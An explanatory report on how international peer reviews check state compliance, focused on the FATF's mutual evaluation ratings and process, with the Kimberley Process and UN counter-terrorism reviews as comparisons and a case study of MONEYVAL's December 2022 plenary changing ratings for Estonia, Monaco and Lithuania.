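# Peer review of states: how the FATF, the Kimberley Process and the UN counter-terrorism body check compliance, and what could carry over to AI safety obligations

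## What are these reviews, and whose rules do they check?

A peer review of a state examines how well that state follows an international rule or standard. Other states carry out the assessment, decide on the findings, or do both. Governments use peer review in fields including money laundering, nuclear safety, trade and human rights. A review normally ends with a written report containing recommendations, which the state has no legal duty to follow.

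The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, did the most to develop peer review, and its members have examined one another's economic policies since 1961. The usual definition comes from an OECD paper, Pagani's *Peer Review*, which describes a "systematic examination and assessment" of one state's performance by other states, meant to help it make better policy, adopt good practice and meet agreed standards. Bao and Hall, in *Peer Review and the Global Anti-Corruption Conventions*, also quote Pagani's point that the examination is non-adversarial and relies heavily on trust among the states involved.

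Bao and Hall also describe how a review usually runs. The state answers questionnaires about its compliance. Experts from other states study the answers and often travel to the country to question officials and people outside government. They then write a report that describes the country's law, measures it against the standard and recommends improvements. They submit the report to the host body, typically a secretariat or a committee of member states.

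### Other ways of checking on states

The least demanding check is self-reporting. Several treaties on trafficking and slavery from the years after 1945 had no other check. The parties sent their laws to the UN Secretary-General, and nobody had the job of examining them. *Monitoring Compliance in International Criminal Law* (2024), a survey of how treaty bodies supervise states, repeats an earlier verdict that reliance on the parties alone is "an invitation to abuse". Most peer reviews still begin with a self-report, but they add a reader from another government who can ask questions about it.

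An international agency can also carry out inspections itself. Under the UN convention against torture, a standing subcommittee visits prisons and other places of detention. The International Narcotics Control Board, which supervises the drug treaties, sends missions to a few countries each year and makes confidential recommendations. In both cases the agency reaches its own findings and does not need other governments to agree to them.

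A court decides whether a state broke the law and what the legal consequences are, but someone has to bring the case. *Monitoring Compliance in International Criminal Law* points out that this works badly for some rules. If a country neglects its laws against money laundering, the harm is spread over many other countries, and perhaps none of them has enough at stake to sue. A peer review doesn't require an injured party, and it doesn't assign liability.

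### Three sets of rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the standards against terrorist financing and money laundering, which is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful money. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial economies, convened it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. It issued its Forty Recommendations less than a year later, in April 1990, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. Fifteen governments and the Commission thus wrote the first version of rules that now apply almost everywhere. The rules require a country to make laundering a crime, have its banks identify customers and report suspicious transactions, and give its authorities the power to freeze and confiscate assets.

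The FATF lists 38 countries and territories as members, and it suspended one of them, Russia, in February 2023. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to other countries, which brings the network to more than 200 jurisdictions, according to *Global Network* by CFATF, the Caribbean body. Even Nauru, a Pacific island of some 10,000 people, adopted anti-laundering policies, although it had no financial institutions, according to *Monitoring Compliance in International Criminal Law*. The FATF's form of peer review is called mutual evaluation. Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work, and the plenary, the meeting of all members, adopts a report with ratings. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the same method in their own assessments.

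The Kimberley Process deals with rough diamonds, which rebel movements in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere sold in the 1990s to help pay for their wars. Reports by the campaigning organisations Global Witness (1998) and Partnership Africa Canada (January 2000) exposed the trade, and a UN panel confirmed their findings on Angola in March 2000. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), the industry and the governments of diamond countries feared a consumer boycott. In May 2000 the main producing and trading countries met industry representatives and campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa. After 30 months of negotiation they agreed on a certification scheme, which came into force in January 2003.

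A country in the Kimberley Process must pass laws that let its officials trace rough diamonds from mine to export. It must issue a forgery-resistant certificate with every shipment and publish figures on production and trade. It may trade rough diamonds only with other participants, so a producer that stays outside loses most of its lawful market. By November 2014 the scheme had 54 participants representing 81 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant. Review teams usually consist of officials from three other countries and people from the diamond industry and civil society. They visit only if the government agrees. The visits became best known for a dispute over the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe.

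Of the three sets of rules, the UN's rules on terrorism were written by the fewest states and formally apply to the most. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council, which has fifteen members, unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and control its borders. The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), made up of all fifteen Council members, to monitor compliance. None of the many treaties against particular terrorist acts that states had concluded since 1963 had set up such a body.

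The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), a staff of experts, assesses countries on the Committee's behalf. It prepares a written assessment of each state, which it shares only with that state, and visits countries with their governments' approval. By September 2024 it had made more than 205 visits to over 119 countries, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do*. In December 2025 the Council renewed CTED's mandate for three years.

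Of the three, CTED fits the idea of peer review least well. *Compliance through Collegiality* (Dimitropoulos, 2014) defines an international peer review as monitoring by a team of staff from foreign agencies under the auspices of an international organisation. CTED's assessors work for the UN, and the peers sit on the Committee, whose policy decisions CTED carries out. Its reviews are peer reviews only in the wider sense, and they have much in common with inspection by an agency.

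### What binds a state to these rules

The three regimes have very different legal bases. The UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the duties in resolution 1373 bind all of them, most of which had no vote on the resolution.

The FATF Recommendations are not a treaty. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020* (2015), a legal commentary, notes that the organisation lacks even a binding founding instrument and that its mandate describes itself as non-binding. The FATF's authority rests on what members accept when they join, on the regional bodies, and on the consequences countries can face if they continue not to comply.

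The Kimberley scheme is voluntary. In its report to the UN General Assembly, the Kimberley Process (2006) conceded that, strictly speaking, its founding document binds no one under international law. Participants give the scheme legal force at home by passing their own statutes. According to the same report, the Security Council's endorsement in resolution 1459 of January 2003 gave the scheme legitimacy worldwide.

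Whether a rule is legally binding seems to be a poor guide to how much a government has to fear from a review. If anything, the non-binding rules come with the tougher reviews. *Monitoring Compliance in International Criminal Law* describes the FATF's review as a "hard" mechanism attached to non-binding standards. CTED, the UN counter-terrorism body, checks rules that bind all states, but it needs a government's permission to visit and shares its written assessment only with that government.

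### Four ways a review might change conduct

Most peer reviews cannot punish anyone, so any effect they have must come about in other ways. Pagani's early paper for the OECD describes two. Its definition of peer review includes helping a state improve, which is mostly a matter of learning, and the paper treats peer pressure as a related effect of the review.

Peer pressure works because governments want to keep their standing. Jongen (2021), in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, adds that the harm to a laggard can be material as well as social, because it may antagonise strategic partners and damage business relations. Journalists and campaigners can also use a review's report against their own government, if they can see it.

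Market pressure comes from banks and traders. The FATF calls on its members to restrict, and in the worst cases prohibit, transactions with financial institutions in countries on its blacklist. Its members control access to the most important financial markets, so the threat is serious even for a state that never joined. Lawyers class such measures as retortion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful under international law. The Kimberley Process applies similar pressure by banning trade with outsiders.

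Governments can learn from a review without being threatened. A government may find out from the reviewers what a vague obligation requires, or how another country solved the same problem. An archived OECD explainer gives the example of a country that wants to reduce unemployment, which can avoid costly experiments by studying what its peers have tried. It also says that outside recommendations can help a government win support at home for measures it already favours.

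CTED works out what technical help a state needs and puts the state in touch with donors; the CTC does not provide the help itself. In the Kimberley Process, other participants and the industry provide it. For example, the European Community sent technical advisers to Liberia's mining ministry to help it carry out a review team's 2008 recommendations.

### Capacity or will

Which of these routes matters most depends on why states break rules, and scholars of international law have long disagreed about that. Jongen describes three positions. The enforcement school argues that governments comply when they expect to gain more than they lose, so the remedy is to make detection more likely and penalties heavier. The management school argues that most breaches are inadvertent, because the state lacks staff or money or the text is too ambiguous to follow. If that is right, sanctions are useless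 at best and may do harm, since a fine does not give a state trained bank supervisors. Constructivists argue that states follow rules they regard as legitimate, and that officials who meet regularly can come to see following a rule as the proper thing to do.

In practice, reviewers often don't have to establish whether a state is unwilling or unable to comply before they act, because they can combine pressure with practical measures. In 2006, for example, a UN panel concluded that diamonds from the rebel-held north of Côte d'Ivoire might be entering the legal trade through Ghana. To put pressure on Ghana, the Kimberley Process sent a special envoy, and the President of Botswana, which held the chair, sent a minister to see Ghana's president. The parties also agreed on an action plan that gave Ghana three months to repair its controls, with industry experts to inspect its diamonds, and the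 plenary decided to send a review mission to check the results.

Political will may matter more than the management school allows. Jongen surveyed government delegates and OECD staff who take part in reviews under the OECD's convention against foreign bribery, and interviewed 17 participants. They thought the reviews were good at exposing what states do, applying pressure and spreading knowledge, but were much less confident that any of this produces compliance where political will is missing. These are insiders' opinions (74 replies, from 38.5% of those asked), so they don't measure what states did. But Jongen chose these reviews for their reputation as the most rigorous in the anti-corruption field, and weaker ones would presumably struggle more to produce compliance.

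Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, similarly concludes that in economic policy, peer pressure rarely works unless a government comes to believe that the policy is in its own interest. Neither result settles the question for the FATF, because both come from reviews that carry no market penalty, and a market penalty can change what is in a government's interest.

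### What can shape a finding

All of this assumes that the finding is sound, which depends partly on the method, above all on what reviewers choose to look at. Jongen separates implementation (the state has passed the law), compliance (it acts on the law, for example by prosecuting companies that pay bribes) and effectiveness (there is less bribery). A country can do well on the first and badly on the others. The FATF rates the existence of laws separately from their results, as FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains. Reviewers also need enough time. According to the Kimberley Process's own review of its first three years, its system would have missed some cases of weak or total non-compliance because it left no time for in-depth research.

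The independence of the assessors also matters. An official on loan from another government later returns to it, and that government may have reasons to please or punish the country under review. Permanent staff do not have that problem, but they answer to an organisation that states fund and direct. Using independent experts does not guarantee effective monitoring. *Monitoring Compliance in International Criminal Law* praises the reports of the Council of Europe's expert group on human trafficking, but cites a description of the African Union's anti-corruption board, which is also made up of experts, as "a toothless think tank".

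Peer pressure can also affect the reviewers. According to the OECD explainer, one strength of peer review is that reviewers will later be reviewed themselves, so no country feels singled out. This may well keep reviewers fair, but it also gives them a reason to go easy on a country that will soon be judging theirs. Where members decide by consensus, as in the Kimberley Process, a single government can hold up a conclusion that all the others accept.

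## How does the FATF rate a country?

A mutual evaluation gives a country 51 ratings. Forty, one for each Recommendation, cover technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the required laws, powers and institutions. The other eleven cover effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves its intended results. The FATF's handbook for assessors, the Methodology (FATF, 2022), treats these as fundamentally different assessments.

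The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and follows the version of the Methodology that the FATF adopted in 2022. Latvia was the first country to go through it, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* (2026). MONEYVAL, the regional body in Europe, carried out that review. The FATF itself first used the new method to evaluate Belgium and Malaysia, and its plenary adopted both reports in October 2025. The FATF reviewed Malaysia jointly with a regional body, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering.

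### Rating the law

Each Recommendation breaks down into criteria, which are specific requirements. One criterion, for example, is that banks must keep transaction records for at least five years. The assessors mark every criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met, and then give the Recommendation as a whole one of four ratings:

- Compliant: there are no shortcomings.
- Largely compliant: there are only minor shortcomings.
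- Partially compliant: there are moderate shortcomings.
- Non-compliant: there are major shortcomings.

If a Recommendation has no bearing on a country because of the way its institutions work, the assessors can mark it as not applicable.

The assessors decide each rating by considering how many criteria the country has failed to meet and how important each one is in that country, so one serious gap can outweigh several small ones. No formula converts the marks for the criteria into a rating, so the assessors must judge whether a shortcoming is "minor" or "moderate". Their judgement can matter a good deal, because ratings below largely compliant count towards closer monitoring afterwards.

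Belgium's rating on Recommendation 15 shows how a single gap can cause a country to fail a whole Recommendation. Recommendation 15 covers new technologies, and most of its criteria concern virtual-asset service providers, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. A country has to assess the sector's risks, license or register the firms, supervise them, be able to penalise them, and make them check their customers as banks do. The FATF rated Belgium non-compliant. The summary of findings in *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) notes that Belgium had not designated any authority to license or supervise these firms. Without such an authority, a country can hardly meet the criteria on licensing, inspection or penalties, however well it has studied the risks.

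This was Belgium's only non-compliant rating. It was compliant on 13 Recommendations, largely compliant on 20 and partially compliant on six. The FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rated Malaysia higher, as compliant on 24 Recommendations and largely compliant on the other 16, including Recommendation 15.

### Rating the results

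The FATF introduced separate effectiveness ratings in 2013. Before that, a country received one rating per Recommendation, which covered both the content of its laws and how it applied them. By 2013 many governments had adopted the required statutes, so a rating that rewarded statutes no longer distinguished well between countries. The FATF explains in a leaflet on mutual evaluations that most countries now have the rules and tools they need, but must use them to get tangible results.

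For each of the 11 Immediate Outcomes, the Methodology lists core issues, which are questions about how part of the system works in practice. The assessors answer them using statistics, case files and interviews, and then reach one overall judgement. The scale has four levels:

- High: the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements.
- Substantial: it achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements.
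- Moderate: it achieves the outcome to some extent and needs major improvements.
- Low: it does not achieve the outcome, or does so only to a negligible extent, and needs fundamental improvements.

The word "moderate" is thus kinder than its definition. It is the second-lowest level, and Belgium received it on nine of the 11 outcomes.

| Immediate Outcome | What the country should achieve | Belgium | Malaysia |
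|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand its risks and coordinate its policies | Moderate | Substantial |
| 2 | Cooperate with other countries on information, evidence and extradition | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3 | Supervise financial and virtual-asset firms and have them take precautions | Moderate | Substantial |
| 4 | Do the same for businesses outside finance, such as casinos and law firms | Moderate | Moderate |
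| 5 | Prevent misuse of companies and trusts, and know who really owns them | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6 | Produce financial intelligence and use it in investigations | Substantial | Substantial |
| 7 | Investigate, prosecute and punish money laundering | Moderate | Moderate |
| 8 | Recover criminal assets | Moderate | Moderate |
| 9 | Investigate, prosecute and punish terrorist financing | Substantial | Substantial |
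| 10 | Stop terrorists from raising, moving and using money | Moderate | Substantial |
| 11 | Enforce financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Substantial |

Immediate Outcome 4 is a useful example because the Belgian bar association Avocats.be reproduced much of the assessors' reasoning in its *Synthèse des éléments du rapport d'évaluation du GAFI* (2026). The first core issue is who may enter a profession. The assessors found few problems there, because every profession checks identity and criminal records, and only lawyers may control a law firm. Checks after entry were less systematic.

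The assessors then asked whether supervisors understood the risks. The supervisors of diamond dealers, casinos and accountants understood money laundering very well. The bars, which supervise lawyers, had a limited and outdated understanding. They were still relying on the 2019 national risk assessment because they had received the new one only at the end of 2024, weeks before the assessors arrived.

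The businesses themselves did worse. Most regarded their own sector as low-risk, and they usually checked a client's identity card and filled in a questionnaire without verifying the answers. In 2024 Belgium's estate agents sent the authorities 31 reports of suspicious transactions. Lawyers sent 14, as did business centres, which provide services to companies. Diamond dealers sent one, although the assessors had ranked their sector as the most important of these. There were too few inspections where the risk was highest. Penalties were rare and often anonymous, so they did little to deter others.

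The assessors gave a moderate rating. The entry controls and the better supervisors presumably kept it from being low, but the worst failings were in the most important sectors, and good results from notaries and auditors could not make up for them.

Large sums don't guarantee a good rating either. Malaysia recovered €8.11 billion in criminal assets between 2019 and February 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia has recovered RM37.63bil in assets, a 15-fold increase* (2025), and still received only a moderate rating for asset recovery. About three quarters of the money came from a single scandal, the looting of the state investment fund 1MDB, and most of the rest was recovered tax. For Latvia, MONEYVAL's *Latvia Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2026) records more than €3 billion in seized assets, most of it tied to the liquidation of one bank, and a little over €300 million confiscated.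 Such totals are a poor guide to how a country handles ordinary cases.

Malaysia and Belgium show why the FATF keeps the two sets of ratings separate. Malaysia had no technical rating below largely compliant, and was fully compliant on the offence of money laundering and on the powers of investigators. Yet it struggled to turn investigations into prosecutions and convictions, and received a moderate effectiveness rating in that area. Belgium was compliant on Recommendation 35, which requires a country to have suitable penalties available, but its financial supervisors hardly used them.

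### Risk, context and the burden of proof

The assessors give more attention to the riskier parts of an economy, so they start by forming a view of the country's risks. They consider factors such as which crimes generate the most money, which terrorist groups raise funds there and how much cash is in use. The FATF tells them to begin with the government's own risk assessment but to review it critically. If they still disagree with it after talking to the authorities, they must explain why in the report and base the rest of their work on their own view.

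The assessors then weight each sector by its risk and its importance to the economy. In Belgium they gave the most weight to diamond dealers, less to estate agents, notaries, accountants, casinos and business centres, and less still to lawyers. The weights affect both kinds of rating, so a gap in the rules for diamond dealers would matter more in Belgium than in a country without a diamond trade.

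Context also includes conditions that a government can't quickly change, such as the independence of its courts or the level of corruption. Assessors may use these to explain a poor result but not to excuse it, since the FATF applies the same standard to all countries. A poor country with weak courts can receive a low rating for reasons that have little to do with its current government's efforts. This is hard on that government, but the ratings are meant to show foreign banks and authorities how well the system works, and the causes of its weaknesses matter less for that purpose.

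The FATF's (2022) procedures place the burden of proof on the country. Its government must supply information showing that it complies and that its system is effective. This is practical because the government holds the records, and a small team of visitors could not search a whole administration for evidence of failure. It also means that missing information counts against the country. Belgium lacked complete figures from its prosecutors' offices on legal assistance to other countries, and the FATF concluded that it could not show that it cooperated systematically whenever required, particularly in cases outside Brussels. Those offices may have been cooperating well. A reader cannot tell from the rating alone whether a country performed poorly or kept poor records, and the quality of national statistics varies a great deal.

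### From scoping to plenary

The plenary decides the order in which countries are reviewed. The FATF gives most weight to the age of the last report, which should ideally be between five and eleven years old, and then considers risk and the size of the economy and financial sector. Each plenary normally discusses two or three reports. With three plenaries a year, the FATF would discuss 36 to 54 reports in the planned six-year cycle. At two per plenary, it would fall just short of covering its 38 members.

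The assessors start work long before they visit a country. Other governments report how well it cooperates with them and what risks they see. In the risk and scoping exercise, the assessors use these reports and the country's own material to decide which areas to spend most of their time on. The country also submits its laws and regulations, so that the assessors can do much of the technical analysis in a desk review. They apply the rules in force on the date that submission is due. If the FATF changes a standard after that date, it checks the country against the new text only in the follow-up.

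The assessors use the visit mainly to judge effectiveness. They question ministries, police, prosecutors and supervisors, and meet banks and other businesses that have to follow the rules. The FATF planned visits of about 13 to 16 working days for the current round. MONEYVAL's team spent two weeks in Latvia. The regional bodies are supposed to use the same or similar procedures, but the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) allows them some flexibility.

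The ratings describe the country at the time of the visit, and recent reforms may earn little credit for effectiveness. Belgium introduced automatic detection of unusual payments through lawyers' client accounts in January 2025, the month the visit began. The assessors noted the system, but it was too new to have produced any figures.

After the visit, the team drafts the report and a list of the most important actions the country should take. It revises both in a second draft after the country comments. Reviewers from outside the team check the draft's quality and its consistency with other reports. The team and the country then meet to discuss their remaining disagreements, and the largest unresolved ones go to the plenary, which can change a rating.

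The timetable allows at least 27 weeks between the visit and the plenary. That step took about eight months for both Belgium and Malaysia, and the FATF published their reports in December 2025, about ten months after the visits. The FATF last amended its procedures (FATF, 2022) in June 2026, so countries that start later may have different intervals.

### What the 2022 method changed

The 2022 Methodology kept the two-part design but put even more emphasis on effectiveness. It also made assessors concentrate more on the main risks. The FATF says countries should not concentrate on lower-risk areas merely because it is easier to open investigations and win convictions there. It criticised Belgium, for example, for favouring money-laundering cases with easily accessible assets over complex ones. The Belgian authorities were short of staff and chose cases by how profitable an investigation was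 likely to be.

The most visible change is in Immediate Outcomes 3 and 4. Under the 2013 method, Outcome 3 covered supervision and Outcome 4 covered the precautions that businesses took, both across all sectors. A country with well-run banks and careless estate agents received ratings that blended the two. The new method assesses supervision and precautions together, but rates the financial sector separately from other sectors.

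The separate ratings already show a clear pattern. By mid-2026, the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* covered seven countries: Austria, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. All except Belgium received a substantial rating for the financial sector, and all except Singapore received only a moderate rating outside finance. The sample is small and not typical of the world, but the old blended ratings would have made this gap much harder to see.

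The FATF also shortened the cycle from an average of about ten years to six and made its recommendations to countries more specific. Each country now receives a roadmap of key recommended actions to complete within three years. Malaysia's includes a sustained increase in prosecutions and convictions for money laundering.

### Does effectiveness mean less crime?

Malaysia's task also illustrates the main criticism of the method. Convictions measure what the authorities do, but the system's purpose is to reduce money laundering and the crimes it makes profitable. A country can convict more people without achieving that, and more convictions might even mean that there is more laundering to punish.

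Ronald Pol, a researcher on money-laundering policy, made this argument in his 2018 article *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*. He argues that most of what the FATF calls outcomes are activities or outputs, and that a country can do well on them without showing any effect on crime. The Belgian findings on businesses outside finance fit his description. The assessors counted inspections, penalties and reports of suspicion, and judged how well people understood the risks. They did not measure how much criminal money passed through the diamond trade, or whether it was rising or falling.

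In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued that the evaluations lack the data needed to judge whether the controls work. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much money criminals launder in a given country, let alone a series of estimates from before and after a reform. Without such a series, on this view, even diligent assessors can't separate the effect of the controls from everything else that makes crime rise or fall.

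The FATF defends its approach partly by comparing it with what came before. A rating based on whether prosecutors bring cases is more informative than one based on whether a statute allows them to, and the Belgian and Malaysian results support this. The Methodology has a higher objective, which is to protect the financial system and the wider economy from criminal money, but assessors are not expected to rate a country directly on it. They rate the 11 narrower goals, which are supposed to contribute to it. This is sensible because a visiting team can find out in a few weeks whether supervisors inspect casinos, but not how much the inspections reduce drug trafficking.

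Some of the evidence shows results rather than just activity. Confiscation, for example, takes money away from criminals, and the FATF judges the amount against the country's risks. It faulted Belgium for confiscating too little given the criminal economy it faces.

The critics are right about the label, however. Jongen distinguishes between passing a law, acting on it and reducing the problem. The FATF's effectiveness ratings mostly measure whether a country acts on its laws and how intelligently it chooses where to act. That is useful to know, but the FATF goes further when it tells governments that good results "demonstrate a safe and robust financial system". The ratings can't support that claim unless someone also shows that countries with better ratings have less laundering, which is very hard to do because laundering is hidden.

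## Who decides a FATF rating, and how independent are the assessors?

The assessors propose a country's ratings, and the plenary decides them. The plenary debates only a short list of disputed points, which leaves out most of the 51 ratings. On those points, governments can overrule the assessors who visited the country, and the public minutes of a December 2022 MONEYVAL meeting show how they do it.

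### The assessors and their obligations

Under the FATF's October 2024 procedures, which it has since amended, a team usually has five or six assessors, with at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement (FATF, 2024). Governments lend the assessors, and most come from FATF members, which must all contribute people. Each assessor must complete a training course, and if possible at least one should have done an evaluation before. The FATF also considers languages, the country's legal system and whether a candidate can communicate "with diplomatic sensitivity".

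FATF staff support the team by drafting the annex on technical compliance from the assessors' analysis and advising on how past plenaries have interpreted the standards. The procedures require them to support both the team and the country impartially. A team may have only one member who has done an assessment before, so the staff's knowledge of precedent probably gives them a good deal of influence over the draft.

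Before seeing confidential papers, assessors sign an agreement to disclose any potential bias and any conflict between their task and their professional or private interests. Disclosure does not in itself disqualify an assessor. The rule concerns the assessor's own interests, but the interests of the government that employs the assessor are a harder problem.

MONEYVAL's *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026) address that problem more directly. A government under review may not approach assessors outside the formal process or try to influence them through their superiors at home. Contact must go through the secretariat or take place in its presence. The rules also bar a country's external consultants from meeting with the assessors and from seeing drafts. Both restrictions on consultants come from principles MONEYVAL adopted in December 2022, after some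 delegates complained that countries were outsourcing their evaluations to consultants.

Drafts, internal discussions and the country's answers are confidential. The host government has to guard against listening devices in the rooms where the team deliberates. This secrecy partly protects the assessors from lobbying while they write. It also prevents outsiders from comparing the draft ratings with the final ones, unless a body publishes minutes as detailed as MONEYVAL's.

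### Three reviewers who can only comment

Three outside reviewers normally check the team's work. Two come from the FATF and one from another body that carries out evaluations, and none may come from the same country as an assessor. They look at the plan for the visit, the draft analysis of the country's laws and the second draft of the report. They check whether the analysis supports the ratings, whether the recommendations are achievable, and whether the report is consistent with the FATF's earlier decisions.

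The reviewers cannot change the report. The assessors decide what to do about the reviewers' comments, but they have to answer every substantive one. The comments also go to the country and later to all the delegations, so a team that rejects a reviewer's criticism may have to defend its rating before governments that have read the criticism.

### From draft to plenary

At least nine weeks before the plenary, the team and the country's officials meet face to face to settle as many disagreements as they can. Assessors must explain, in notes sent with each draft, which views they will not change and why, so the officials should know these positions before the meeting. The co-chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group, a working group that prepares the plenary's decisions, attend when they can, which helps them see which disagreements are serious.

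Six weeks before the plenary, the draft goes to all members and observers, who have two weeks to comment. The co-chairs then draw up a list of key issues, usually five and at most seven. The list may include disputed ratings, questions about how to interpret a standard, and inconsistencies with earlier reports. The co-chairs must consider what the country and the other delegations most want to discuss. As far as possible, FATF staff who helped prepare the report should not take part in the selection.

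The working group debates the issues first and reports any consensus to the plenary for information. The plenary then spends three to four hours discussing the report, mostly effectiveness and the roadmap of recommended actions. The country makes an opening statement, and the assessors can speak on any point.

The plenary changes a draft only by consensus, so the burden is on whoever wants a different rating, higher or lower. The assessors don't need to win a majority for their view, and the country can't veto a rating it dislikes.

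Once adopted, however, the text is "a report of the FATF, and not simply a report by the assessors". The plenary has the final say on its wording, and the assessors must make sure the report contains every change the plenary agreed, including any they argued against. The assessors are therefore independent only in what they propose.

Under MONEYVAL's current rules, the chair decides whether members have reached a consensus, which does not have to be unanimous. The chair considers how many delegations spoke, how well they argued and what MONEYVAL has done in the past. The chair also considers the views of the assessors and of MONEYVAL's scientific experts, a panel of up to five specialists who advise on the standards. If there is no consensus, the draft stands.

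### Estonia, December 2022

The record of MONEYVAL's *64th Plenary Meeting* (2023) shows a regional body following much the same sequence of steps, though it was still using the previous round's method and rules. Its working group discussed the draft report on Estonia on 5 December 2022, and the plenary considered it two days later.

The working group considered the ratings for Immediate Outcomes 4 and 5 and left them unchanged. It found the analysis of Outcome 1 adequate. It proposed raising Estonia's rating for Outcome 2, international cooperation, from moderate to substantial, and the plenary agreed without substantive debate. The minutes do not give the reasons.

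That left Outcome 6, the use of financial intelligence. A country's financial intelligence unit receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyses them and passes the useful ones to the police. The assessors had rated Estonia moderate. They had no major concerns about two of the core issues but made two serious criticisms. The reports from businesses were poor and did not match the country's risks. The unit also relied heavily on the police to tell it whom to look at, and did not identify targets on its own.

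Estonia described its strengths on each core issue and compared its statistics with those in the reports on New Zealand, Finland and the Netherlands. The FATF's representatives praised the assessors' analysis and warned against comparing countries on a single figure. They suggested that the plenary focus on whether the unit's information met the police's operational needs. Portugal asked how usable the reports were, and Germany asked whether recent improvements in the unit's resources would last.

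Fifteen delegations and the United States, an observer, then supported an upgrade to substantial. They argued that the unit gave the police what they needed. Banks, one of the most important sectors, filed 70% of the reports, and cryptocurrency firms were making progress. Only the firms that set up and administer companies were failing to report. The United Kingdom was the only delegation to side with the assessors. It argued that their two criticisms called for major improvements, so moderate was the right rating.

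The British argument followed the FATF's scale, on which a country that needs "major improvements" is rated moderate and one that needs "moderate improvements" is rated substantial. The FATF and Latvia then asked to change "major improvements" to "moderate improvements" in the key findings and to introduce the two criticisms with a softer phrase. The plenary adopted the report with these amendments.

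The final rating is not in the minutes, but FATF's *Estonia's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* lists it as substantial. Estonia received that rating on three of the 11 outcomes, two of them because of changes made that week. The summary in MONEYVAL's *Estonia Fifth Round Mutual Evaluation Report* (2022) accordingly calls for a "moderate improvement" in the unit's capacities and working practices.

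The delegations disagreed with the assessors about how serious the facts were, but nothing in the minutes suggests that the assessors had got a fact wrong. The ratings don't reflect the assessors' concern, though the published summary still criticises the unit's heavy reliance on the police and calls the matter a priority. *MONEYVAL* (Csúri, 2023), a short notice of the report, accurately lists the use of financial intelligence among the areas where the body found Estonia substantially effective, but does not indicate that the assessors had concluded otherwise.

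### Other changes at the same meeting

The plenary discussed Monaco the next day. The assessors had rated it low on international cooperation. Monaco wanted a moderate rating and pointed out that only five of 502 foreign requests for legal assistance had led to an appeal under a procedure introduced in 2018. Monaco had repealed that procedure on 30 November, eight days before the debate. It also argued that its refusals to extradite suspects were a problem under only one bilateral treaty.

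The assessors replied that the five requests concerned large and complex cases. The police had carried out all five, but none of the results had gone back to the countries that asked. The extradition problem could arise with any country, because it came from how Monaco's courts interpreted the rule that an act must be a crime in both countries. Replies from the financial intelligence unit could take more than 60 days.

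Eight delegations supported the upgrade, partly because Monaco had given them good information in the past. A scientific expert thought the existing rating adequately reflected the shortcomings in the law. The minutes record no delegation siding with the assessors, and the plenary agreed by consensus on a rating of moderate.

Lithuania's case was a follow-up, in which a country asks for a new technical rating after changing its law. Lithuania wanted a higher rating on Recommendation 24, which covers information about who owns and controls companies. The experts from Albania and Azerbaijan who examined the request still saw several material deficiencies, while the FATF thought only two main ones remained. Four delegations spoke for the higher rating, nobody clearly opposed it, and the chair concluded that the rating could go up. According to MONEYVAL, the text would need some modifications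 "to justify the upgrade".

| Rating | Before | After | Where the change was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Outcome 2 | Moderate | Substantial | Working group |
| Estonia, Outcome 6 | Moderate | Substantial | Plenary |
| Monaco, Outcome 2 | Low | Moderate | Plenary |
| Monaco, Recommendation 5 | Compliant | Largely compliant | Working group |
| Lithuania, Recommendation 24 | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Plenary |

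The only downgrade concerned Monaco's law against terrorist financing. During that discussion, CTED, the UN counter-terrorism body, stressed that countries must write the requirement into their laws strictly. The downgrade did little harm to Monaco because only ratings below "largely compliant" count towards closer monitoring. Lithuania's upgrade raised a rating from below that level, so it no longer counts.

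### Are governments going easy on one another?

Some of the support at this meeting fits the suspicion that governments are generous because they will be assessed too. Monaco backed Estonia's upgrade on Wednesday, and Estonia backed Monaco's on Thursday. Lithuania and Estonia supported each other on the same day.

The delegations may also have sincerely thought the assessors too harsh. Outcome 2 is about cooperation with other countries, so a government that says Monaco answered its requests well is giving relevant evidence. That evidence is incomplete, though, because a country whose simple requests went smoothly can't say much about the five complex ones.

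Delegations don't seem to have traded favours more generally either. Of the fourteen delegations other than Monaco that supported Estonia, only three (Cyprus, Malta and Poland) then spoke up for Monaco. Germany and the United States also supported Estonia, although as FATF members they answer to the FATF's plenary and could expect little from Estonia in return. The United Kingdom, another FATF member, was the one that objected.

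Ratings would drift upward somewhat even if every delegation were honest. A country has reason to contest only the ratings that are too low. Other delegations can challenge a generous rating, but they know the country less well than its own officials do and may not want the quarrel. The key issues will therefore tend to include more ratings that the assessors set too low than too high. Across the two evaluations, ten effectiveness ratings came up as key issues, of which three went up, seven stayed the same and none went down.

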